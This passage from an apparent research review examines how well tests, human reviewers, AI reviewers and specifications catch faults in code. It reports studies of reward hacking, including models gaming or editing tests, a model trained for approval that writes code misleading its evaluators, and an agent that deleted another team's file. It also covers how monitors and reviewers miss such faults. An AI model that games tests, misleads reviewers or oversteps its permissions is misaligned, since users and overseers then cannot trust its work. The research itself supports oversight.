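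None of these studies put the same flaw into both a large program and a small one, or into both a program in an ordinary language and one in a restricted language. The case for small programs and restricted languages therefore rests mostly on reasoning. It seems strong to me in one respect, which is that reviewers with a fixed number of hours can spend more time on each line of a shorter program.

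### Comparing the methods

The table counts planted flaws or malicious programs, depending on the study.

| Study | How people or tools checked the code | Caught | What the authors knew about the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-a-Vote | Inspection by two pairs of students | All but one, by at least one pair | That testers and auditors would examine the program |
| Pvote | Inspection by experts | 2 of 3, by at least one expert | How the review would work |
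| Wheeler | Automatic tools and coding rules | 30 of 40 | Nothing about these tools and rules |
| Ernst and colleagues | Automatic proof about data flows, with human judgment | 79 to 82% of 57 | The checker's source code and early results |
| Holland and colleagues | Human judgment with an analysis tool | 82 to 92% of 62 | That research teams would analyze the apps |
| Briglia and colleagues | Quick inspection after a warning | 1 of 28 chances | How an earlier study had tested reviewers |

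Inspection produced both the best and the worst results, so the conditions must matter a great deal. The Hack-a-Vote students had a week and knew the program well, while the practitioners in 2026 had a few minutes with unfamiliar files. Automatic and tool-assisted white-box methods gave more consistent results. The data-flow checker did well even though its opponents had studied it, but it didn't cover flaws outside the property it proved.

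The table has no row for black-box testing because none of these studies measured it. The plans of the people who hid flaws suggest that a predictable test is easy to avoid. Several Hack-a-Vote pairs designed flaws around the tests they expected, and Yee and Wagner chose a flaw intended to survive the standard election test. Wheeler notes that good tests could expose every contest program that miscounted on all dates, but a program that cheats only on Election Day would pass a test run on any other day. Such tricks break the conditions that the guarantee from random testing depends on.

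### Why the results don't give a degradation figure

Measuring degradation requires testing the same check on both ordinary and hidden faults, but each of these studies tested only one kind. The missing result can't be taken from a different experiment. People missed about half the faults in the experiments on ordinary faults, while the Hack-a-Vote pairs missed about a fifth of the hidden ones. Subtracting these rates would give a degradation of minus 30 percentage points, which would imply that hiding a flaw makes it easier to find. The students more likely did better because they had a week instead of a few hours and already knew the program.

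Pvote had only three planted flaws, chosen to differ in difficulty. With two easy flaws and one hard one, or the reverse, the miss rate would have been very different. Wheeler's analysis is limited in another way, because Wheeler measured how well tools, rather than people, caught programs written to fool human readers.

These experiments also involved little optimization. The students and Yee could imagine a reviewer's reaction, but they could not submit a flaw, see whether it passed and try again. The Red Teams did this only a few times. A training process can do it thousands of times without any insight into how reviewers think. But people can plan flaws that even extensive trial and error would be unlikely to produce, so these experiments could either overstate or understate how well review would work against trained models.

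A direct measurement would have one group of reviewers check copies of the same programs, some with ordinary faults and others with planted flaws. The researchers would assign the copies at random and give every reviewer the same time and instructions. They would then show the people who planted the flaws which ones reviewers had caught, and repeat the experiment with new reviewers for several rounds. If the miss rate rose from round to round for planted flaws but stayed the same for ordinary faults, the researchers could attribute the rise to the feedback. The DARPA program had the rounds and the feedback, but no matching set of ordinary faults.

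## Experiments with AI models trained to pass tests or please reviewers

DARPA's Red Teams received feedback on their apps only three times, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning receives scores for the programs it writes thousands of times. If unit tests provide the score, a program might earn 1 for passing all of them and 0 otherwise. If developers want programs that people approve of, the score usually comes from a reward model trained to predict people's ratings.

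Neither kind of score is the same as correctness. In the first section's invented example, discarding every program that method A rejected raised the share of correct programs from 80 to 95 percent, but A missed every faulty program that remained. Training a model to pass tests can likewise raise the share of correct programs while leaving the tests unable to catch the remaining faulty ones.

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Three claims about reward hacking in code are easy to confuse: models pass tests without meeting the specification, their code misleads human readers, and human readers catch faults the tests missed. All three could be true, but most experiments provide evidence for only one.

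### Ten evaluators and a model trained on two easy tests

Wen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that training can lead a model to write code that misleads readers. They first trained a fairly small language model to imitate correct solutions to problems from APPS, a collection of algorithmic programming exercises. Each exercise has 34 unit tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

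Wen and colleagues next trained the model to win human approval. They had too few human judgments of code to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to see how their evaluators worked. The evaluators often relied on their own tests, writing an average of 2.4 simple ones per program and avoiding complicated inputs. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the exercise.

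This crude stand-in resembled human judgment quite well. Its verdicts correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The evaluators' verdicts correlated less closely with whether the program was correct (0.49).

The evaluators were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. Wen and colleagues had hired 20 and dropped those who did careless work or cheated in a practice round. Each evaluator had ten minutes to read an exercise and a program, run the program on inputs of their choice, and say how confident they were that it was correct. The software blocked copying so that nobody could paste the code into a chatbot. A correct verdict given with full confidence earned $9, and a wrong one earned $1.

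Wen and colleagues sampled 250 exercises and had evaluators judge programs written by the model before and after training. The evaluators did not know which version had written a program, and none of them saw the same exercise twice.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that evaluators approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

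The second row gives the miss rate, which worsened by 18.3 percentage points. The evaluators' approval rate for all programs, correct or not, rose by 14.3 points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. By the end, the evaluators' verdicts were wrong almost half the time.

A verdict counted as approval only if the evaluator was more than 50 percent confident that the program was correct. Evaluators who said they were unsure about a wrong program therefore counted as having caught it, which slightly understates both miss rates.

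Nine of the ten evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, even though they spent a little longer on them and wrote slightly more tests. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The miss rates come from roughly 100 exercises that the model got wrong both times, and by a rough calculation the 95 percent interval for the degradation is about 5 to 32 points.

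### Why the evaluators missed more

Wen and colleagues looked at the programs and the evaluators' explanations, and found that wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator tried before the model was trained, but could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests afterward. The evaluators made up these tests on the spot, so the model could not have trained on them, but they resembled the easy tests it had trained on. A held-out test therefore gives little protection if it checks the same simple cases as the visible ones.

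The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated branching. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which the programs passed.

Evaluators often began by looking for lines that could fail in unusual cases, such as code that reads past the end of a list. After training, the model wrote fewer such lines, as one would expect if selection removes the familiar faults first.

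Training may have made the wrong programs more nearly correct, which would be a less troubling explanation for part of the result, since a program that fails on fewer inputs is harder to catch. Wen and colleagues give full test results for four pairs of wrong programs. The trained model's program passed more of the tests than the original model's in two pairs and fewer in the other two. In one of those two, it passed only 27 percent of the tests, compared with 58 percent for the original model's program, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote. Being nearly correct therefore can't explain every case, but four hand-picked examples don't show how much it explains overall.

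The experiment also can't show whether inspection or testing got worse, because each evaluator used both. It measured what people do when they have ten minutes to check the code however they like.

Wen and colleagues then trained the model again, rewarding it only when its program passed all of an exercise's tests. The share of correct programs increased, and the miss rate rose much less than it had with two tests. The harm therefore came largely from the weak two-test reward, and training a model on tests does not have to make its code more misleading.

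They also tried an automatic detector that examines a model's internal activity. An earlier version had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but on this model the detector did little better than guessing. This is one reason not to assume that results about planted flaws, such as those from the voting machines, also apply to flaws that arise from ordinary training.

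### Objections to the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and concluded that flaws in the training setup may explain much of the effect. Their strongest evidence concerns a different part of the study, in which a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The setup cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable, and it gave the reward model no access to the stories. Training under these conditions could teach the model to sound right but not to answer correctly.

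Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the story experiment using a newer model and the full stories, along with some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original it had not improved. When they went back to the short stories and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result seems to have depended on details of the setup.

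They did not repeat the programming experiment and used no human evaluators. They found that the programming setup cut off about 30 percent of the exercise descriptions. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

These limits weaken the claim that the experiment represents ordinary training, and they could also explain the unreadable code. They probably don't explain the whole rise in the miss rate, because the model that had to pass all the tests presumably trained under the same limits and misled evaluators much less. The limits may still have made the effect larger by leaving the model with fewer exercises it could solve honestly.

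According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that cut-off text and limited information are realistic features of human evaluation. This is a reasonable defense of limiting what a judge sees, but a less convincing one for hiding part of the exercise from the model that has to solve it.

There seems to be no published replication of the programming experiment with human evaluators, so the 18-point figure is a single estimate, based on a small model, a very weak reward and hurried students. It is good evidence that optimizing for a hurried reviewer can raise the miss rate, but we can't reliably infer from it how much the rate would rise with a current model and an experienced reviewer.

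### Tests that no correct program can pass

There is much more evidence that models game tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed the tests in two existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the written specification. For the discount function, such a test might expect a $100 order to cost $91. A program can pass that test only by violating the specification. The researchers told models to follow the specification, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if they found a flawed test.

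One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. On 349 of these problems, each with one test altered to contradict the specification, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time. When the tests also contradicted one another, it passed 54 percent. On 103 short exercises from LiveCodeBench, each with one altered test, it passed only 2.9 percent.

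Zhong and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- **Instructions.** On short exercises with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 percent. On the SWE-bench problems, the rate only fell from 66 to 54 percent.
- **A way out.** When models could end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench problems fell from 54 to 9 percent. The option made much less difference to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.
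- **Repeated attempts.** Letting models submit several times, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average pass rate on the unaltered problems from 80 to 83 percent and the cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent.
- **Hidden tests.** Cheating fell almost to zero when models could not see the tests, but they also solved fewer of the original problems.

The result for hidden tests fits the theory of random testing, since an author can't tailor a program to tests it can't foresee. But visible tests help an honest programmer understand the specification, and hiding them takes that help away. A compromise is to show the author some tests and hide the rest.

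These percentages can't be used as miss rates for normal work. No honest solution could pass the tests, so the experiment doesn't show how often models cheat when an honest solution would pass. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on altered versions of easy problems than on altered versions of hard ones. They tested finished models and didn't train any, so the experiment shows that models will exploit tests, but not that training on tests taught them to.

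### Hidden tests for the same specification

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) used tasks that do have an honest solution. They asked AI agents, models that can edit files and run programs on their own, to build 30 pieces of software, from a small data reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see and run an average of 59 tests per task, each covering one feature. The researchers then ran an average of 93 hidden tests per task that combined the same features. For a database, visible tests might check sorting and filtering separately, while a hidden test would use both in one query.

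They measured the gap

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Code had an average gap of 43 to 48 percentage points between its visible and hidden pass rates. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines in the reference solution and 100 points for those with more than 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one.

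Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap as agents kept revising their programs. More optimization did not reliably narrow the gap and never eliminated it, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. This pattern resembles the over-optimization of reward models that Gao and colleagues found, although the typical gap stayed about level with one of the three ways of organizing the search.

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong. A test that combines features is harder to pass even for an author who has never seen the visible tests. Suppose each feature of a program works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. The program would pass 95 percent of single-feature tests but only 81 percent of tests that combine four features (0.95⁴), a gap of 14 points without any gaming. An agent that worked from the specification alone would have been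 a useful comparison, because a smaller gap for that agent would point to optimization as the cause.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a stricter definition, counting a program as reward hacking only if it passes the visible tests and a separate check finds copied test values or hard-coded answers. Failing the hidden tests is not enough, since an ordinary bug can also make a program fail them.

Research on a model's tendency to cheat needs the strict definition, but someone deciding whether to use a program cares only whether it works, not why it fails. For that person, SpecBench shows that visible tests can miss a great deal in large programs.

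Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found hidden tests less useful. They had agents solve LiveCodeBench exercises in a setting where cheating was easy, then compared three ways of detecting cheating against human review: hidden tests, an AI judge, and a check for edited test files. The AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. This is consistent with SpecBench, because Gabor and colleagues wanted to catch cheating in short exercises, where a reader can often see it in the code, while Zhao and colleagues wanted to find out whether large programs worked.

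### Cheating rates in 2026

Recent measurements of reward hacking differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports that agents took shortcuts in more than half of runs on machine-learning tasks with an optional shortcut built in. Warning agents to keep their results valid lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The rate was 16.3 percent on one task whose data contained nothing to learn. Agents often read the test answers on that task too, but the judges did not count this as reward hacking unless the final submission benefited from it.

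Telling a model not to cheat may not reduce cheating at all. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes figures that apparently come from tests in 2025 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The rate of reward hacking was 80 percent with the original instructions and 95 percent with an added request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. Zhong and colleagues found far more encouraging results on short exercises, so relying on instructions without measuring their effect on the task in question would be unwise.

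The newest comparison across models is *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking benchmark covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The table adds figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

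| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates cover agents' work in general, and the headline figures don't separate programming from other tasks. In the one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up storage shared by software teams and deleted a large file that another team was using. That is part of software work, but the agent wasn't writing a program to pass a test. The definition also covers crossing boundaries that an agent should respect, not just gaming a score. A rate of 0.8 percent therefore doesn't mean that 99.2 percent of a model's test-passing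 programs pass without cheating, or that they are correct.

The table shows that current training doesn't inevitably produce high cheating rates, since all these models are recent and the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. It also makes the relationship between cheating and ability less clear. Zhong and colleagues found in 2025 that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for more capable models, probably because those models are better at building software that works. Developers' efforts to discourage cheating may now matter more than ability does.

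Any such rate may also be too low, because researchers can count only the cheating they detect. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case its search of past evaluations found, but warns that the search may have missed others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids unreliable judges by building shortcuts into tasks whose use a program can detect. This makes the count more reliable, but only for shortcuts the researcher thought of.

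### Maintainers who reviewed code that had passed

The best support for the third claim, that readers catch what tests miss, comes from METR (2026). METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches (code changes) to their own projects. The patches addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had accepted years before. They did not know who or what had written each patch.

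The maintainers accepted 68 percent of the human patches. They had no access to their usual automatic tests, and standards may have changed since the projects first accepted these patches. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68. After this adjustment, it estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

The adjustment relies on two assumptions: that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. Suppose they accept 34 percent of the AI patches that pass the tests. Dividing by 0.68 implies that half of the patches are good. But if maintainers also accept one bad patch in five, the share of good patches, *g*, has to satisfy

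0.68*g* + 0.20(1 − *g*) = 0.34,

which gives *g* = 0.29. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved more than one wrong program in five even before training, so METR's estimate may be too generous to the patches.

However, a maintainer's rejection of a patch does not necessarily mean that the tests missed a fault. Maintainers could object that a patch failed to solve the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality, and only the first two objections concern faults that the tests missed. Complaints about quality became more prominent with some later models, but The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that many rejections were for functional errors. Nobody ran new tests to confirm the maintainers' complaints, and people who turn down a third of previously accepted patches are probably wrong some of the time.

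OpenAI notes that benchmark tests can also be too strict. Developers wrote them to check one particular change, so they may reject a different but valid solution. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed the 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid patch.

METR gives other reasons for caution. The AI models had one attempt and received no comments, while human developers normally revise a patch after review. With better instructions, the models might have fixed many of the quality problems reviewers raised. The study covers only three projects. An earlier METR comparison had a similar result, but it involved 18 much larger tasks, one model and METR's own staff as reviewers.

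METR's results don't show whether its maintainers were better at catching faulty code than the students in Wen and colleagues' study, whom the trained model misled. The maintainers rejected half of the patches, but they might still have accepted many faulty ones. METR did not measure a miss rate because it had no independent record of which patches were wrong. Unlike the students, the maintainers also knew the projects well and had no ten-minute limit.

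The two studies also differ in what the models had been trained to do. Wen and colleagues chose a reward that imitated their evaluators, so training worked directly against the habits those evaluators relied on. As far as is publicly known, no one had trained METR's five models on these maintainers' decisions. The maintainers' review was therefore like method B in the first section's invented example, where the author had not selected for faults that method B misses. Their review could catch faults that the tests missed partly because it was a different check.

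That advantage could shrink if models are trained on maintainers' decisions to accept or reject patches. These decisions are an obvious choice of reward, and open-source projects have published years of them. A model trained this way would probably write code that maintainers like better, and some of it would actually be better. Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that maintainers would also miss a larger share of the remaining faults, but nobody has measured this with professional reviewers.

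## Trials of human reviewers helped by AI reviewers and specifications

Training a model on people's approval does less harm if those people miss fewer faults. In 2024, OpenAI tried to help its raters catch more faults by giving them an AI assistant. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes this assistant, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to comment on code written by ChatGPT. Much stronger models have since replaced it, but later trials had the same problems.

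To get programs with known bugs, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle ones into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors then described each bug as if they had just found it in a review. They were also supposed to confirm that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Nobody enforced this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both AI critics and the researchers. The contractors were therefore mildly optimizing the programs to get past a reviewer, though the reviewer was an AI and not a human.

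Contractors who had not inserted the bugs then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the programs, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because the contractors made fewer comments. They also mention that contractors sometimes didn't know the relevant Python libraries and that some of the bugs were hard to find.

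In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. Their reviews were much more complete than those of people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer trivial or invented problems than CriticGPT's reviews, though still more than those of people working alone. Other contractors preferred the assisted reviews to unassisted ones more than 60 percent of the time, a modest lead over the 50 percent that would mean no difference. This preference measures the quality of the written review, not whether the reviewer would have approved a faulty program.

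A critic that lists more problems is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include false ones. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. Their procedure generated 28 candidate reviews of each program and picked the one with the highest value of

*R* + *λk*,

where *R* is a reward model's score for the review, *k* is the number of passages it comments on, and *λ* is a bonus for each passage. Raising *λ* produced more complete reviews with more false claims. The researchers didn't know which setting would help raters most, and OpenAI acknowledges that false claims sometimes led raters into mistakes.

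No published trial seems to have tested whether help from AI reviewers or specifications would reverse the effect that Wen and colleagues measured, in which training a model for human approval raised evaluators' miss rate from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. To reverse it, an AI reviewer would have to catch 38 percent of the faults that the evaluators missed (1 − 29.6/47.9). The evaluators would also have to accept those findings and keep searching as hard as before, but an experiment with professional developers suggests that they would search less.

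### Developers who started from an AI review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analyzed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The programs were 75 to 528 lines long, and the researchers had added 48 problems across the Java and Python versions. About 70 percent of these made the code harder to maintain. The rest were functional faults, such as a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

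Developers started their code reviews with no existing review, with a review by GPT-4, or with a review that listed every problem added to the code. The researchers had written the complete reviews themselves but told developers that an AI had generated them.

| Starting point | Added problems found (median) | Different lines that reviewers commented on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 371 |
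| Complete review | Usually 100% | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42 percent of the added problems on average. Developers who were given these reviews found hardly anything that GPT-4 had missed, because they concentrated on the lines it had commented on. If they had kept the problems it found and caught half of the rest, as they did without help, they would have reported about 71 percent. Developers with GPT-4's reviews also reported more minor problems than unaided reviewers did, saved no time and felt no more confident.

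With 24 reviews for each starting point, the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. A rough calculation from the published regression gives a 95 percent interval for the effect that runs from halving to doubling the odds of finding a problem. If half of unaided reviewers find a problem, the share of aided reviewers who find it could be anywhere from 33 to 66 percent.

The developers who received a complete review kept nearly all of it, so people seem to accept correct comments. The outcome then depends mostly on how much the AI finds, and current models find far more than GPT-4 did. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that its three AI reviewers caught 85, 88 and 91 percent of malicious changes to open-source software, and that the projects' own tests did not help. A developer who only relayed comments from a reviewer that good would outperform most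 unaided reviewers. But the remaining faults would all be ones the AI had missed, and an author optimized against the AI would leave only faults of that kind.

Tufano and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing developers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own. This should preserve the benefit of having the developer and the AI search the code separately.

More recent trials have mostly measured other things. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes experiments at Meta in which reviews took longer when reviewers could see AI-written fixes, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the fixes too. The delay disappeared when Meta collapsed the fixes on the reviewer's screen. The result doesn't show whether reviewers caught more bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still cites Tufano and colleagues'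 experiment for how AI reviews affect human reviewers. If that experiment were repeated with a current model, I would expect a higher share of faults to be found, but reviewers' attention might narrow in the same way.

### Overreliance on a passing check

An AI review that finds nothing may also make people less careful. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation, in which 36 people each used an AI agent to write six short Python functions. Two of each person's functions had a fault that the automatic checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. People could read the code, run it on their own inputs or question the agent.

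They fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished function at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed faults that made the checks fail.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the functions whose hidden fault they fixed and 5.8 minutes on the others. Fixing a fault takes time, so this doesn't show that more time would have helped. There is better evidence that seeing their results helped. Their success rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after they had seen the results for their first three functions, though practice could also explain the improvement.

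A visible failure may have made people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a task with a visible failure, compared with 1 of 11 when a correct function came between the two. The second figure comes from only six people.

The study had no AI reviewer and no group working without AI, so it can't show that AI caused the misses. It does show that people can treat a passing check as good evidence even after a warning that it isn't. Developers have raised the same concern about AI review. One respondent in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) thought reviewers might assume that the bot would have mentioned any other problem. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46 percent of developers were often worried that overreliance on AI would make reviews shallower. Of the most severe problems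 they reported with AI review, this was the only one for which developers offered no helpful strategy.

However, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that open-source projects adopted only 16.6 percent of AI agents' suggestions, a significantly lower share than for people's suggestions. This is reassuring about false alarms, but developers could still miss bugs by assuming that the lines an AI didn't comment on are fine.

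### Specifications that a computer can run

An *executable specification* is a set of examples of what a program must do, written so that a computer can run them. This is black-box testing with the right answers written down in advance. An example for the discount function might be "given an order of $100, when the customer pays, then the amount due is $90." The computer runs the faulty function on 100, gets 100 instead of 90, and reports a failure.

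*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) compared such examples with AI review in three small experiments. Each experiment used five Python functions with one planted bug apiece. AI reviewers read each function five times without a specification, while a computer ran the examples.

The first experiment used textbook mistakes, such as a wrong boundary or a mishandled leap year. Anthropic's Claude found all five bugs every time. The second used code that looked sensible but broke a professional convention. Claude found three of those bugs every time and a fourth in four of its five attempts. It never found the fifth, a function that interpolated interest rates differently from the way bond markets do. In all five attempts it raised some other concern and declared the function correct.

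For the third experiment, Zietsman used four AI reviewers. The table shows how many times out of five each one found the bug.

| What the function calculates or checks | Claude | Codex (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for an aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| The "gas day" used in energy trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| The order of diagnosis codes in a medical record | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
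| A ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| An electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function swapped the rules for jet and piston aircraft, so it required jets to carry 45 minutes of reserve fuel instead of 30. Claude stated the swapped figures as the official rules every time. An executable specification catches this bug even if every model gets the rule wrong, because the specification contains the figure 30.

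The executable specifications caught all 15 planted bugs, but they could hardly have missed any, because each specification contained an example aimed at its bug. A team writing examples for a real project doesn't know where the bugs will be. The AI reviewers also weren't told the conventions, so the experiments compare a check that contains the right answer with one that doesn't. Zietsman did not test human reviewers or measure false alarms. The results are useful mainly as evidence that AI reviewers can be excellent at catching familiar bugs but useless at catching unfamiliar ones.

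Giving the AI reviewer a written specification might close much of the gap. In the first attempt at the second experiment, Claude could simply compare the code with comments that happened to state the conventions, so Zietsman had to remove the comments. But *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models judging code against written requirements tend to criticize correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. Running an example avoids this problem because the result, like Wheeler's compiler warnings, doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgment.

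As with other tests, a team would have to hide some of the examples from an author optimized to pass them. A formal specification would not need to be hidden, because a proof can show that the code meets it for every input.

### When the author and the reviewer are related models

Zietsman argues more broadly that an AI reviewer is a poor check on code written by the same model or a close relative. Both learned from similar data, so the reviewer may not have learned the rule that the code breaks. Some companies already work this way. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI uses the same Codex model to write and review code.

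Even models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models, based largely on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree 33 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, so as models improve, the share of errors they have in common may grow even as the total number falls.

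Multiple-choice questions are very different from code review, however. *When Does a Second Model Help?* also compared separate reviews by the same model and found that 52.2 percent of all distinct findings appeared in both. A second review by the same model therefore turns up some new findings, but we can't tell from this figure how many faults both reviews missed.

Some of the research has the same weakness as the reviews it studies, because AI models did part of the work and a blind spot they share with the tested models could go unnoticed. Claude proposed the design of Zietsman's experiments. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested Claude models on plausible but wrong code changes, and one of those models also computed the statistics and drafted the paper. For one of the paper's questions, Claude models classified the reviews and no person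 checked the classifications. The researchers disclose all this.

The usual reply is to choose a more independent reviewer, and Zietsman's third experiment gives this some support, since Gemini found the fuel bug that Claude always missed. But the developer's name is a poor guide to independence. Codex also comes from a different company than Claude, yet it found and missed exactly the same bugs, so adding it would have caught no additional bugs. Amazon Q, which ran on an older Claude model, missed a bug that the newer one always caught. A team would do better to test each pair of reviewers on known faults and count how many both miss.

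None of the four would have caught the bug in the medical function. A rule that none of the models has learned has to come from a person who knows the field or from a specification based on that person's knowledge. Zietsman therefore recommends specifications first, with AI review used mainly for structural and design problems that are hard to state as examples.

A specification is an outside source only if the model that wrote the code didn't also write the specification. Zietsman cites work by Ma, Zhang and colleagues in which tests written by language models reflected the models' own patterns of error. But AI drafting makes detailed specifications practical. Fonseca, Lima and Faria found that automatic drafting at BMW often saved developers a full day per feature, by the developers' own estimates. Someone still has to check the drafts, and although short examples are easier to read than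 code, a reader may overlook a missing example just as readers overlook missing code.

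## Evidence from programs with machine-checked proofs

A *formal specification* states in mathematical notation what must be true of a program's output for every possible input, whereas an executable specification covers only the examples that someone wrote down. To show that a program meets the formal specification, the author needs a proof, which a computer can check line by line. This is the strictest form of white-box reasoning, since nobody can skip a step or accept one because it looks right.

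### A sorting function and its proof

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, treats verified code as a combination of an implementation, a specification and a proof. Here is an implementation that sorts a list of whole numbers:

```
def insert(x, items):
    if not items or x <= items[0]:
        return [x] + items
    return [items[0]] + insert(x, items[1:])

def sort(items):
    if not items:
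        return []
    return insert(items[0], sort(items[1:]))
```

`insert` puts one number in its place in a sorted list. `sort` sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and inserts the first number into the result.

The specification requires that each number in the output of `sort` be no larger than the next, and that every number occur exactly as often in the output as in the input.

The proof uses induction, which means assuming that the functions work on shorter lists and showing that they then work on lists one number longer. It starts with `insert`, and has to show that if `items` is in order, the result is in order and contains `items` plus *x*:

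- If `items` is empty or *x* is no larger than its first number, *x* goes in front. Everything after it is at least as large, so the result is in order.
- Otherwise the first number stays in front. By the assumption about shorter lists, the rest of the result is in order and contains *x* and the remaining numbers. All of these are at least as large as the first number, so the whole result is in order.

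The proof for `sort` is now short. `sort` returns an empty list unchanged, which meets both conditions. For a longer list, we assume that `sort` correctly sorts everything after the first number, and `insert` then adds that number in the right place.

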